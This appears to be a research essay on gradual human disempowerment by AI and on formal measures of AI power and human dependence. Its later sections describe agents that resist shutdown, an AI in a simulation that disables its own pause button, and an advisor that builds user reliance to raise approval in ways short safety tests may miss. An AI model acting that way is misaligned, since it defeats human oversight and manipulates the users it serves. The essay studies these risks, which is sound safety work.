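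Kulveit and colleagues also apply the argument to culture. An ideology that destroyed its followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep such an ideology going without human believers.

The main historical evidence comes from *rentier states*, which live largely on income such as oil revenue. Their governments need less from their citizens and can often be less responsive to them. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the output of AI models, draws the same comparison and argues that the tax should be passed before governments lose their reason to care. Its claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is overstated, since the Saudi and Omani governments have spent oil money on jobs and services for their citizens. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The evidence from oil states therefore supports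 the claim that being needed matters, but it also suggests that strong institutions can survive a fall in that need, at least while they still rely on people to run them.

The change could begin before AI replaces anyone. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants. If such teams win business while their work drifts away from what their human members value, the drift will spread. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, adds that institutions may start to treat human deliberation as a slow and expensive step. They then delegate more to AI, people lose the ability to do the work, and eventually nobody can challenge the result. These steps are plausible but not inevitable, and an institution that notices the loss of skill early can retrain people.

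*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that the argument assumes institutions serve people well enough today for the existing checks to work. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want. If the argument is restated as a fall in dependence on people, it assumes even less, only that people have some influence now and that some of it comes from being needed.

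### Everyone, or everyone else?

Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that, if AI systems do what their owners want, most people may lose power but some will gain it. If wages vanish, the income will go to whoever owns the capital. Even if AI systems earned money, governments could tax it. Davidson finds it hard to see how the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would lose control, since they could ask truthful AI advisers for warnings and would be few enough to cooperate. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

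This is a good correction to the idea that power disappears from human hands. For the many people who own little, though, the result would be much the same. Ownership also protects people only while a state enforces it, so small shareholders would depend on a state that no longer needed them. In *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Jan Kulveit complains that people keep assuming some other institution will solve the problem. They expect the state to make up for lost wages, and culture or democracy to restrain the state, although a falling need for humans weakens all of these at once.

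Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes gradual scenarios for including plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and hardly any that slows the process down. People in these scenarios mostly watch, whereas in the past they have organized. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and unions in the creative industries have recently gone on strike over AI. The workers AI displaces will often be highly skilled, which may help them organize.

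Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's labour protections may soften the shock, and the Chinese Communist Party can control deployment more tightly than the American government does. Early decisions may be hard to reverse, as Britain's choice of a railway gauge was in 1846. People may even act before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls this a *social singularity*, a break in social life caused by the expectation of extremely advanced AI and large enough to redirect AI's development.

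This makes a smooth, worldwide slide less likely, but it doesn't remove the mechanism. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. Emerson's weaker parties could gain by forming a coalition because the stronger one still wanted to spend time with them. But a union of people whose work nobody needs has much less to withhold. Such people can still riot, though Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and policing to make revolt harder. Collective action is therefore likely to achieve the most while institutions still depend on people, and the rules it wins then may last. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupts them.

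Anyone who claims that the loss would be permanent must separately explain why people could never restore their influence. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that growing dependence, or even a period without control, doesn't establish that the loss would be permanent.

### Rivals or a single supplier?

A customer with two interchangeable AI suppliers is like the middle person in a line of three. But the competition comes from the companies, which lose money when a customer goes elsewhere. An AI system that doesn't care whether anyone uses it has no reason to outbid a rival.

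Two services may also be less separate than they look.

| What the services share | Can a customer play one off against the other? | Can one stand in if the other's model fails? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model nor owner | Yes | Usually |
| The model only | Yes, but the model's developer may set terms for both | No, if the fault is in the model |
| The owner only | No | Yes, if the owner allows it |
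| Both | No | No |

If two services have the same owner, that owner can act like Emerson's coalition by threatening to withdraw both together. If services share a model, one weakness can make several of them fail under the same conditions. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish this *common-mode failure* from a failure that spreads from one service to the next. For example, ten hospitals that buy scheduling services from ten companies may all lose them on the same morning if every company uses the same model.

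Such a failure doesn't by itself give anyone bargaining power, because it comes with no demand. But if a model had aims of its own, its copies might all refuse the same task without first agreeing to. Replacing one copy with another wouldn't help, and the system would come closer to meeting the conditions for power than any single copy could.

Real competition wouldn't protect people from every harm either. Davidson imagines about 20 frontier AI companies, and hundreds of firms that adapt their models, competing to sell assistants that flatter users and play down the risks of handing over control. Each company has little power over its customers, who can leave at any time, but people as a whole lose control because the products they prefer encourage them to give it up.

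### Skills, fallbacks and spare suppliers

Using several suppliers reduces each one's power over the customer, if they don't share a model, an owner or a cloud provider. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that the number of safeguards matters less than what they all rely on. A government may also be able to close every supplier at once, so a customer worried about that needs a supplier abroad or a model on its own computers. Using several suppliers does little to reduce dependence on AI in general.

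An organization whose staff can still do the work themselves depends less on AI suppliers as a group. Those skills also make it easier to switch a system off, but only if enough people have them and can take over in time. A hospital that keeps two experienced schedulers for work that used to need forty still knows how to do the scheduling, but has too few people to take it over.

A tested fallback deals with this more directly. The hospital group could run one day a month without its AI system, see which operations it has to cancel, and train or hire people until the number of cancellations is acceptable. Without such a test, managers may discover only in an emergency that the backup needs the same data centre as the AI system.

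All of these precautions cost money, and the competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe will push firms to drop them. A hospital that pays for both AI and trained reserve staff has higher costs than one that pays only for AI. Regulators may therefore have to require reserve staff in essential services, as they require banks to hold capital. Reserve staff would then keep some bargaining power because hospitals would need them, but the rule would not help the much larger number of people whose work no institution needed even as a backup.

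## What do option-based measures of AI power leave out?

Option-based measures rate an agent by the range of outcomes or goals it can reach. They can miss people's growing dependence on an AI system if the model used to calculate them treats people as a fixed part of the environment. If the model includes how people respond to the system's demands, the scores rise as dependence grows. But the scores don't show whom the system has power over, or how much people would lose if it stopped working.

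### POWER

The usual model of an agent in its surroundings is a *Markov decision process*. It lists the states the world can be in, the actions the agent can take in each, and the chance that each action leads to each next state. These chances depend only on the present state and the chosen action, not on how the agent got there. Backgammon fits this description from one player's side, with the opponent's replies treated as part of the surroundings, like the dice.

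A *reward function* adds a goal by giving each state a number. A discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1 sets how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the POWER of a state s as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can collect from s if its goal is R, averaged over many possible goals. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can't change where it already is. The fraction converts the total into a typical reward per step. For example, if the agent can move to a state with a reward of 0.8 per step and stay there, and γ is 0.9, its discounted later rewards add up to 7.2. Multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.8.

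Suppose the reward for each outcome is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, independently of the others. An agent with only one possible future then has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two lasting outcomes takes the better one, which is worth 2/3 on average, so its POWER is 2/3. With n outcomes to choose from, POWER is n/(n + 1).

Turner and colleagues tested the claim that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power whatever their goals. They proved that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, dying leads to a single "game over" state, so most goals favour staying alive. The same reasoning suggests that many agents would resist shutdown.

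Turner and colleagues acknowledged that they did not yet understand when agents that seek POWER would disempower others. Thorstad (2026) builds on this in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objecting that an agent with more POWER is better placed to achieve its goals, but those goals, such as saving the whales, might not involve disempowering anyone.

### Empowerment

*Empowerment* is the most information an agent's actions can carry about what its sensors later detect. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), treat the agent as the sender of a message and its own sensors as the receiver:

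empowerment = maximum of I(A; S)

A is the agent's next few actions, S is what its sensors detect afterwards, and I is their *mutual information*, the number of bits that one reveals about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable sensor states the agent can reach, so eight states give 3 bits and one gives 0 (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013, *Empowerment*).

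Klyubin and colleagues wanted a general guide to which situations are good for an animal or a robot, without designing a new one for each task. They saw sugar for a bacterium, social rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person as ways of having more options. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) applies the idea to language models, using the options an agent has as a proxy for how capable it is.

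Empowerment is defined without reference to goals, while POWER is an average over goals that the analyst must choose. Neither was originally designed to measure how much anyone depends on the agent.

### Serve or refuse

Suppose an AI system can either serve a person or refuse. The service is worth 10 to the person. Doing without it is worth 8 now, but only 2 after years of reliance. This could happen, for example, through the reliance on an assistant's memory that Dorri and Zwick describe.

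| | Now | After years of reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Service, value to the person | 10 | 10 |
| Doing without, value to the person | 8 | 2 |
| Person's dependence | 2 | 8 |
| AI's reachable outcomes | 2 | 2 |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| POWER | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The person's dependence has quadrupled, but neither score has changed, because the AI can still bring about only the same two outcomes.

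### Letting the person respond

A defender of these measures can reply that the example leaves out what the AI could get in return for its service. Suppose the AI can demand a concession that lowers the person's payoff by any whole number from 1 to 9. The person accepts if the concession would lower their payoff by less than losing the service would, and otherwise goes without the service.

At first, the person will give up only 1 unit of value in return for the AI's service, so the AI can reach three outcomes: free service, no service, and service in return for that unit. After years of reliance, the person will give up as many as 7 units, so the AI can reach nine outcomes.

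| | Now | After years of reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Person's dependence | 2 | 8 |
| Largest concession the person accepts | 1 | 7 |
| AI's reachable outcomes | 3 | 9 |
| Empowerment | log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits | log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits |
| POWER | 3/4 | 9/10 |

This reply succeeds without any change to either formula. A Markov decision process already includes people's responses in the chances that each action leads to each next state. The first version of the example wrongly assumed that the person would never give anything up, however much they came to need the service. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, likewise defines an agent's power by what it could bring about given other people's "actual dispositions".

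In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) proves more generally that when an AI can only give advice, its POWER and empowerment can't fall as a person relies on it more, provided it can recommend anything the person could do. In the model, the person follows the advice some fraction of the time and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The result holds because raising that fraction never removes a future the AI could have brought about.

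A driver has two routes to work and takes the familiar one unless an assistant recommends the other and the driver follows the advice. If the driver never follows it, the assistant has 0 bits of empowerment and a POWER of 1/2. If the driver follows it half the time, the values are 0.32 bits and 0.58. If the driver always follows it, they are 1 bit and 2/3, the same as if the assistant were driving.

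The scores still depend on how the analyst divides up the outcomes. If demands could come in half-point steps, the AI in the serve-or-refuse example would have 5 outcomes now and 17 later. Its POWER would be 5/6 and then 17/18, even though the finer steps wouldn't change the person's dependence. A difference in POWER is therefore informative only when the scores come from models with the same level of detail.

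POWER also assumes the agent makes the best use of its options. Turner and colleagues point out that anyone could, in a sense, choose a winning lottery ticket, but it is odd to say they have the power to win. They offer a second version of POWER that counts only what the agent knows how to do. An AI that had never discovered that the person would give way could still score 2/3 on this version, even if the person's dependence were 8.

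### Three kinds of power, one score

Wentworth's *Three Notions of "Power"* distinguishes dominance, bargaining power and getting what one wants. Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424, had *dominance* because others submitted to him. Kevin Systrom had *bargaining power* after selling Instagram to Facebook for $1 billion, although the company had only 13 employees for him to command. Benjamin Jesty, an English farmer, *got what he wanted* in 1774 when he protected his family from smallpox by infecting them with the milder cowpox. Smallpox killed the king of France that same year, despite his authority and wealth.

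POWER and empowerment come closest to the third notion, while Emerson's theory is mainly about the second. Now that the person in the example depends heavily on the AI, the AI can enforce seven demands by threatening to withdraw its service. Suppose it could instead enforce them by threatening to publish the person's secrets, which is closer to dominance, or had learned to do seven new things that required nobody's cooperation. In each case it would have nine available outcomes and the same POWER and empowerment scores. A high score therefore doesn't show whether finding the person another supplier would reduce the AI's power.

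The boundaries between the three notions are open to dispute. Wentworth suggests that the emperor had little bargaining power because he often gave foreign envoys more valuable gifts than they brought, but the emperor may have had bargaining power and chosen not to use it. Wentworth also expects advanced AI systems to rely less on dominance than people do. A commenter objects that defence, law and taxation depend on dominance, and that a credible threat can create bargaining power, as when a robber points a gun.

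An AI and the people it bargains with also have power over each other. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) identifies two sources of people's leverage: the AI's need for them and the losses they can impose on it if bargaining fails. A count of the outcomes available to the AI reflects this leverage only if the model includes how the leverage changes which of the AI's demands people would accept.

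According to Wentworth, the ability to get what one wants can't be measured on a single scale, because knowing how to prevent smallpox doesn't help with reversing ageing. Tarsney proves a related result about options. Suppose that in one position, an agent can rule out any one of four possible outcomes, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that dreads one outcome and likes the rest equally will prefer the first position, while an agent that wants only one outcome will prefer the second. POWER can rank the two positions only because the analyst has chosen which goals to average over.

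### Power over whom?

Emerson's objection to "X has power" applies to these scores too. An AI that serves one person whose dependence is 8 has nine possible outcomes. An AI that serves two people whose dependence is 2 each has three possible outcomes for each person, so nine combinations. Both AIs have 3.17 bits of empowerment and a POWER of 9/10, but the first can take up to 7 from one person, while the second can take only 1 from each of two.

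An agent can also score highly without having power over anyone. Thorstad imagines a large closed network of harmless states in which an agent only counts sheep. If it could choose among 99 ways of counting them and stay with its favourite, its POWER would be 99/100, higher than that of the AI with the dependent user. Empowerment has a similar weakness. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that empowerment can be large even when nothing the agent influences matters to anyone's goals.

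Including people's responses doesn't fully solve this problem. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested. By Tarsney's definition, each friend has absolute power over the order, but none depends on the others in a way that explains this power. An agent's options can increase because other people need the agent, but also because they are polite or don't care.

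The analyst also has to decide whose options to count. Suppose the AI can only serve or refuse, and the company that runs it sets the terms. The AI's empowerment then stays at 1 bit, while the company's rises to 3.17 bits as the person becomes more dependent. A study that scored only AI systems would miss this increase.

### Power that nobody uses

Option-based measures largely account for unused power because, like Emerson's definition, they count what an agent could do. An AI that always serves people for free gets the same score as one with the same options that demands a lot in return.

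Option-based measures do less well when people give way before anyone asks. Suppose the dependent person stops criticizing the company behind the AI, hoping to stay on good terms with it, and this silence lowers the person's score by 5. The person keeps quiet whether the AI serves, refuses or demands something more, so the loss occurs in all nine outcomes. The AI still has the same nine outcomes, and its own scores are unchanged.

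### When the agent does nothing

Suppose a power cut stops the AI. The person would have lost 2 in the early days, and now loses 8. The AI has not acted, and it gains nothing from the person's loss. In the model with demands, the AI's scores rise with that potential loss only because it can threaten the person with it. If the AI can't make demands, it still scores 1 bit however much the person relies on it.

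This omission is reasonable in a measure of the AI's power, because a system that can't demand anything has no more power over the people who depend on it than a river has over the farming town it supplies. It would be a serious gap in a measure of how dangerous dependence has become. An option-based measure could partly reflect the hospitals' dependence on the faulty scheduling system. An analyst could model the hospitals as less likely to shut the system down as they come to rely on it, which would usually raise its score because it could do more before anyone stopped it. But the score would still leave out the harm its mistakes do to the hospitals.

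Empowerment, as Klyubin and colleagues define it, also excludes effects the agent can't sense. If a patient can make a particular neuron fire but never perceives the result, this control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon can observe it. Likewise, if the scheduling system receives no data about cancelled operations, its ability to cause cancellations adds nothing to its empowerment.

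*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) opens with two ways humanity might lose control of its future. In one, highly intelligent agents take power and resources from people to pursue their own goals, behaviour that POWER helps to explain. In the other, thousands of narrow AI systems compete for people's attention and resources and have become difficult or impossible to remove. Each of those systems might have few options and a low POWER score. To explain why they are so hard to remove, a researcher would have to look at what people would lose without them.

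## Can a formal measure take dependence into account?

A formal measure can account for dependence if it includes what people could still get without the AI system's cooperation. Most published measures of people's power include only what they get while the AI behaves as expected, so they can stay constant or rise as people lose the ability to do without the AI. The main exception is a measure called guaranteed value, although the model built around it covers only one way of becoming dependent.

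In the serve-or-refuse example, the AI keeps providing a service worth 10, while the value of doing without it falls from 8 to 2. A measure that takes dependence into account should change.

### POWER with more than one player

Turner's original POWER treats everyone else as part of the environment. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a 2021 project by Stavrianos that Turner mentored, extended the measure to games. It defines a player's POWER as the best reward the player could get if everyone else kept their current strategies, averaged over possible goals.

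If the 10, 8 and 2 are averages over the person's goals, the person's POWER is 10 both before and after the fallback gets worse, as long as the AI's strategy is to serve. If the AI's strategy were to refuse, the worse fallback would lower POWER from 8 to 2. The measure therefore reflects the worse fallback only once the AI has stopped serving.

The project had a different purpose. According to *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, one of its major results was a proof that POWER is scarce in constant-sum games, where any gain for one player is a loss for the others.

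A later version pairs a human with an AI that learns much faster. The human first learns the best way to pursue each possible goal with no AI present. The AI then learns its best behaviour while the human's stays fixed, and the human's POWER is how well this fixed behaviour works with the AI present. On a three-by-three grid, a human who shares the AI's goals has the most POWER when both are in the centre, where each has the most moves. If their goals are unrelated, the human has the most POWER when the AI is in a corner.

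This version can pass the test, depending on the AI's goals. If the AI shares the person's goals, it always serves, and the person's POWER stays at 10. If its goals are unrelated, it refuses about half the time, and the person's POWER falls from 9 to 6. But the analyst has to add the worse fallback by hand, because a person who learned everything before the AI arrived can't come to rely on it.

### Counting the goals people can attain

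Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed giving AI systems the objective of increasing people's power. They developed the idea further in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), which defines one person's power as

power = log₂ of the sum of C(g)^ζ over all possible goals g

C(g) is the chance that the person would attain goal g if they pursued it, discounted for delay. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and the suggested value is 2. Someone who can attain any of eight goals for certain has 3 bits of power.

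Heitzig and Potham derive this form from axioms. For example, adding a goal that the person can't reach must not change their power, and power in two unrelated situations must add up, which is why the formula contains a logarithm. Under another axiom, reliable outcomes count for more. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit, but a person who can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two different outcomes, has 0 bits, because each of the four possible goals has a chance of ½ and contributes only ¼.

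The two papers treat people's expectations about the AI differently. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham had the AI assume that people expect it to take the worst action it hasn't committed to avoiding. They chose this assumption to encourage commitments, not because it is realistic. In the 2026 version, people respond to the AI's past actions but don't know its plans. In both papers, the AI calculates people's power from what it will actually do, not from the worst it could do.

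The measure fails the test because it can stay the same when a person becomes more dependent on the AI. Suppose a person can attain ten goals with the AI's help and eight alone. If the number they can attain alone falls to two while the AI keeps helping, their measured power stays at log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits.

If relying fully on the AI frees enough time to attain twelve goals, the person's measured power even rises, to 3.58 bits, although they can now do only two things alone. An AI that maximizes this measure would encourage the change. That would be good advice if the AI were certain to keep helping, but this may be outside both the person's and the AI's control.

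Heitzig and Potham analyse a case in which such reliance has an unwelcome effect. A person has more power while an AI is running than while it is paused, and the AI can disable its own pause button. It leaves the button working unless the person is too likely to press it or would lose too much power by doing so. In one simulation, the person has 100 bits of power with the AI running and 90 with it paused, and the AI leaves the button working only if the chance of a pause at each step is below about 1 in 11. The 10-bit difference is close to dependence in Emerson's sense, and a larger difference gives the AI more reason to disable the button.

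They also suggest fixing this by making the AI assume that it may stop working or turn against people. The table shows the example under the first assumption, with ζ = 2.

| Assumed chance that the AI fails | Person keeps skills (10 goals with AI, 8 alone) | Person relies on AI (12 goals with AI, 2 alone) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.32 bits | 3.58 bits |
| 10% | 3.27 bits | 3.34 bits |
| 20% | 3.21 bits | 3.07 bits |

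The AI would still encourage reliance at a failure rate of 10 percent, but not at 20 percent. The full objective gives extra weight to times when people have little power, so it could favour keeping the skills even at a lower failure rate. The remedy works, but someone has to choose the rate, and an AI company has an interest in a low one.

### Influence that doesn't help

Other proposals would have an AI increase people's empowerment, a measure of how much information their actions carry about what happens next. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) trained assistants in small grid worlds to increase one person's empowerment. The assistants often reduced a bystander's influence and rewards, for example by moving boxes into the bystander's way. Training on both people's empowerment reduced this harm but also somewhat reduced the first person's reward.

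The revised paper, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measures the harm as the bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, minus their empowerment with the trained assistant. The bystander lost empowerment in between 27 and 96 percent of the generated environments, depending on the conditions.

One could apply the same comparison to the person who receives the help. If the reference assistant always refuses, the person in the example has 3.32 bits with the trained assistant. With the reference assistant, the person has 3 bits at first and 1 bit later. The benefit from the trained assistant appears to grow from 0.32 to 2.32 bits because the person has lost their fallback, even though the assistant's service hasn't improved.

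Empowerment also has a more basic fault as a measure of what people can achieve. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a machine with two modes. In the first, a person can flip any of seven switches over three steps but can't reach any of their four possible goals, and their empowerment is 9 bits. In the second, the switches don't work, but the person can reach any of the goals, and their empowerment is only 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximized empowerment would choose the first mode.

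They recommend measuring goal attainment instead, and suggest monitoring deployed systems by comparing how often people achieve their goals with how often they would by chance. This would detect an assistant that had stopped being useful, but not a decline in how well people could manage without it, because the logs of a service that never fails contain no record of people working without it.

### Reliance that grows with use

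The advice-only AI that Oberman studies seems safe because people can ignore it, but they may ignore it less often as they get used to it. Someone who asks for driving directions may stop checking them once the directions have proved reliable, and after a year may be unable to work out the route themselves.

In the model, each message can increase the share of a person's actions that follow the advice, which otherwise fades:

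next share = (1 − δ) × share + η × (1 − share)

η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. If the share is 0.5, η is 0.1 and δ is 0.02, the next share is 0.54. With messages like this in every round, it approaches 0.83.

Oberman defines the person's power as *guaranteed value*, the most the person can secure whatever the advisor says:

guaranteed value = max over the person's plans of (min over the advisor's messages of the resulting value)

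The person's power is the collection of values they are guaranteed, one for each goal they might have. The central result is that more reliance never raises any of these values and may lower them. A measure of power therefore cannot rise as reliance grows, provided it never increases when every value falls or stays the same. This result does not require choosing which goals to average over, as POWER does.

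As with the AI's own scores, the reason is that when a person relies on an advisor more, the advisor can still do everything it could do before. An advisor that directs 60 percent of a person's actions can imitate one that directs 30 percent by using half its influence to recommend what the person was about to do anyway, so it can do at least as much damage.

The advisor must again be able to recommend anything the person could do, with the same results. That is realistic for a chatbot, but more influence might hurt an advisor that could only say "turn left". The result about guaranteed value also assumes that the person ignores the advice when not following it. The model therefore doesn't cover a driver who takes the recommended detour as a sign of traffic and finds a third route. It is an open question whether such a driver's guaranteed value falls steadily as reliance grows.

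Oberman writes that relying on an advisor lowers a person's guaranteed value even if the advisor is kind. Suppose a person earns 1 point a round by doing a hard but worthwhile task and nothing by doing an easy one. If the advisor always recommends the hard task, the person still earns 1 point. But if the person follows advice 40 percent of the time, their guaranteed value is 0.6, because the advisor could start recommending the easy task.

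### Fifteen rounds or sixteen

An advisor may have reason to build reliance even if it has no interest in power. In Oberman's example, the advisor's reward is the user's approval, and users who rely on it more approve of it more. A message that builds reliance is slightly less useful, so it lowers approval by 0.1 now. It also raises reliance by one percentage point, which adds 0.01 of approval in every later round. The advisor values each round at 95 percent of the one before.

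If the system's memory of the user resets after 15 rounds, a first message of this kind can increase approval for 14 rounds. The extra approval is worth 0.097, which is less than the loss from sending the message, so the best policy is never to send one. If the memory resets after 16 rounds, the extra approval is worth 0.102, which is more than the loss, so it is better to send one.

The effect just above the threshold is tiny, because only the first such message is worthwhile and it raises reliance from 0 to 1 percent. Without resets, the same advisor would send these messages for 64 rounds, until the person followed its advice about 47 percent of the time. If it valued each round at 99 percent of the one before, it would continue until that figure reached about 90 percent. A short safety test might therefore miss a system that builds heavy reliance over months.

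The numbers are illustrative, and the example assumes that reliance raises approval. Experiments would be needed to find out whether it does so among real users, and how strongly.

### Which safeguards limit the loss?

Oberman compares three safeguards.

| Safeguard | Limits the loss of guaranteed value? | Removes the incentive to build reliance? |
|---|---|---|
| A check at launch that each message has limited influence | No | No |
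| A cap on how far the person follows advice | Yes | Not if the cap leaves room for reliance to grow |
| A regular memory reset | Not in general | Yes, if sessions are short enough |

The launch check fails because it compares each message's influence with the person's current reliance, which that influence can never exceed. Every message therefore passes, even as the person's reliance rises.

The cap gives only a weak guarantee over long periods. If each round counts for 90 percent as much as the one before, a 5 percent cap ensures only that the person loses no more than half of the total possible value. If each round counts for 95 percent as much, the same cap allows the person to lose all of it.

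None of the three can undo past harm. Suppose a person starts in a good situation and the advisor keeps steering them towards a bad one that nobody can leave. With reliance capped at 5 percent, the person has about an even chance of still being in the good situation after 14 rounds, and less than a 1 percent chance after 100.

It is also unclear who would enforce a cap, since the people in charge of it may themselves come to rely on AI advice, as Oberman acknowledges.

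The model covers only the habit of following advice. It assumes that people's skills stay the same, and it doesn't include an AI that withholds a service. A memory reset can't bring back a route that a driver has forgotten, though it might restore the driver's habit of checking directions. The definition of guaranteed value is broader than the model and also applies when an AI withholds a service. In the serve-or-refuse example, the worst the AI can do is refuse, so the person's guaranteed value falls from 8 to 2.

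### With the partner and without

Guaranteed value alone doesn't distinguish a dependent person from a poor one. Someone who never had the service and can get only 2 has the same guaranteed value as someone who receives 10 and would drop to 2. Emerson's theory suggests measuring the difference:

dependence = value with the partner − value without the partner

In the example, dependence rises from 2 to 8. Oberman's accounting already includes a similar quantity, a credit for helpful advisors equal to what the person gets from the advisor's actual behaviour minus the guaranteed value. The credit reduces the estimated loss, but as a measure of dependence, the same number is what the person stands to lose if the help stops.

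That double meaning is a reason to report both values as well as the difference. Dependence would also be 8 if the fallback stayed at 8 and the service improved from 10 to 16. The supplier would have the same power over the person in both cases, but the person has become less able to cope alone only in the first.

Losing the partner is different from having the partner do its worst. If the AI could lower the person's value to −5 by also publishing their secrets, the gap would be 15, with 8 due to withholding the service and 7 to punishment. Lawler drew this distinction between withholding and punishment.

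The choice of baseline matters even when punishment is impossible. Suppose a programmer's work is worth 10 with one coding tool, 9 with a rival's, and 2 if the programmer now had to work without AI, but would have been worth 8 had the programmer never used AI. Dependence on the supplier is 10 minus 9, or 1, and dependence on AI suppliers as a group is 10 minus 2, or 8. The difference between 10 and 8 measures how much the programmer has gained from AI, not dependence.

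The result also depends on the period measured. If the programmer loses all AI tools and relearns the work, gaining one point a month until reaching 8, the loss is 8 in the first month but averages 3.75 a month over a year. Keohane and Nye's distinction between sensitivity and vulnerability is a reason to report at least two periods.

Someone must also decide what counts as value. Heitzig and Potham count possible goals because people's actual goals change and are hard to identify. But in Emerson's theory, dependence increases with how much a person wants something, whereas a simple count gives losing a medicine the same weight as losing a favourite font. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an AI could learn which goals are likely and weight them accordingly, but this would help only if the weights also reflected how much each goal matters.

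Adding up many people's dependence raises a further problem, because their fallbacks may not be independent. Suppose ten hospitals each rely on AI for scheduling, and each could hire four temporary schedulers if it lost the system. If the local agency has only eight schedulers, it could cover any two hospitals but not all ten. Adding up losses calculated one hospital at a time would therefore understate the damage from a shared failure. Following the approach Cook and her colleagues used to measure vulnerability, an analyst could avoid this error by removing the AI supplier and recalculating for all ten hospitals together.

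A total can still hide who bears the loss. Heitzig and Potham combine people's power with a formula that gives more weight to those who have little:

combined power = −log₂ of the sum of 2^(−ξ × power) over all people

With ξ at 1, two people with 3 bits of power each have a combined power of 2 bits. If one has 5 bits and the other 1, their combined power is only 0.9 bits, although their individual powers still add up to 6. Applied to what people could do *without* an AI system, the formula would give a much lower result if even a few of them lost nearly every alternative. Choosing ξ is a moral decision because it sets how much one person's loss counts against other people's gains.
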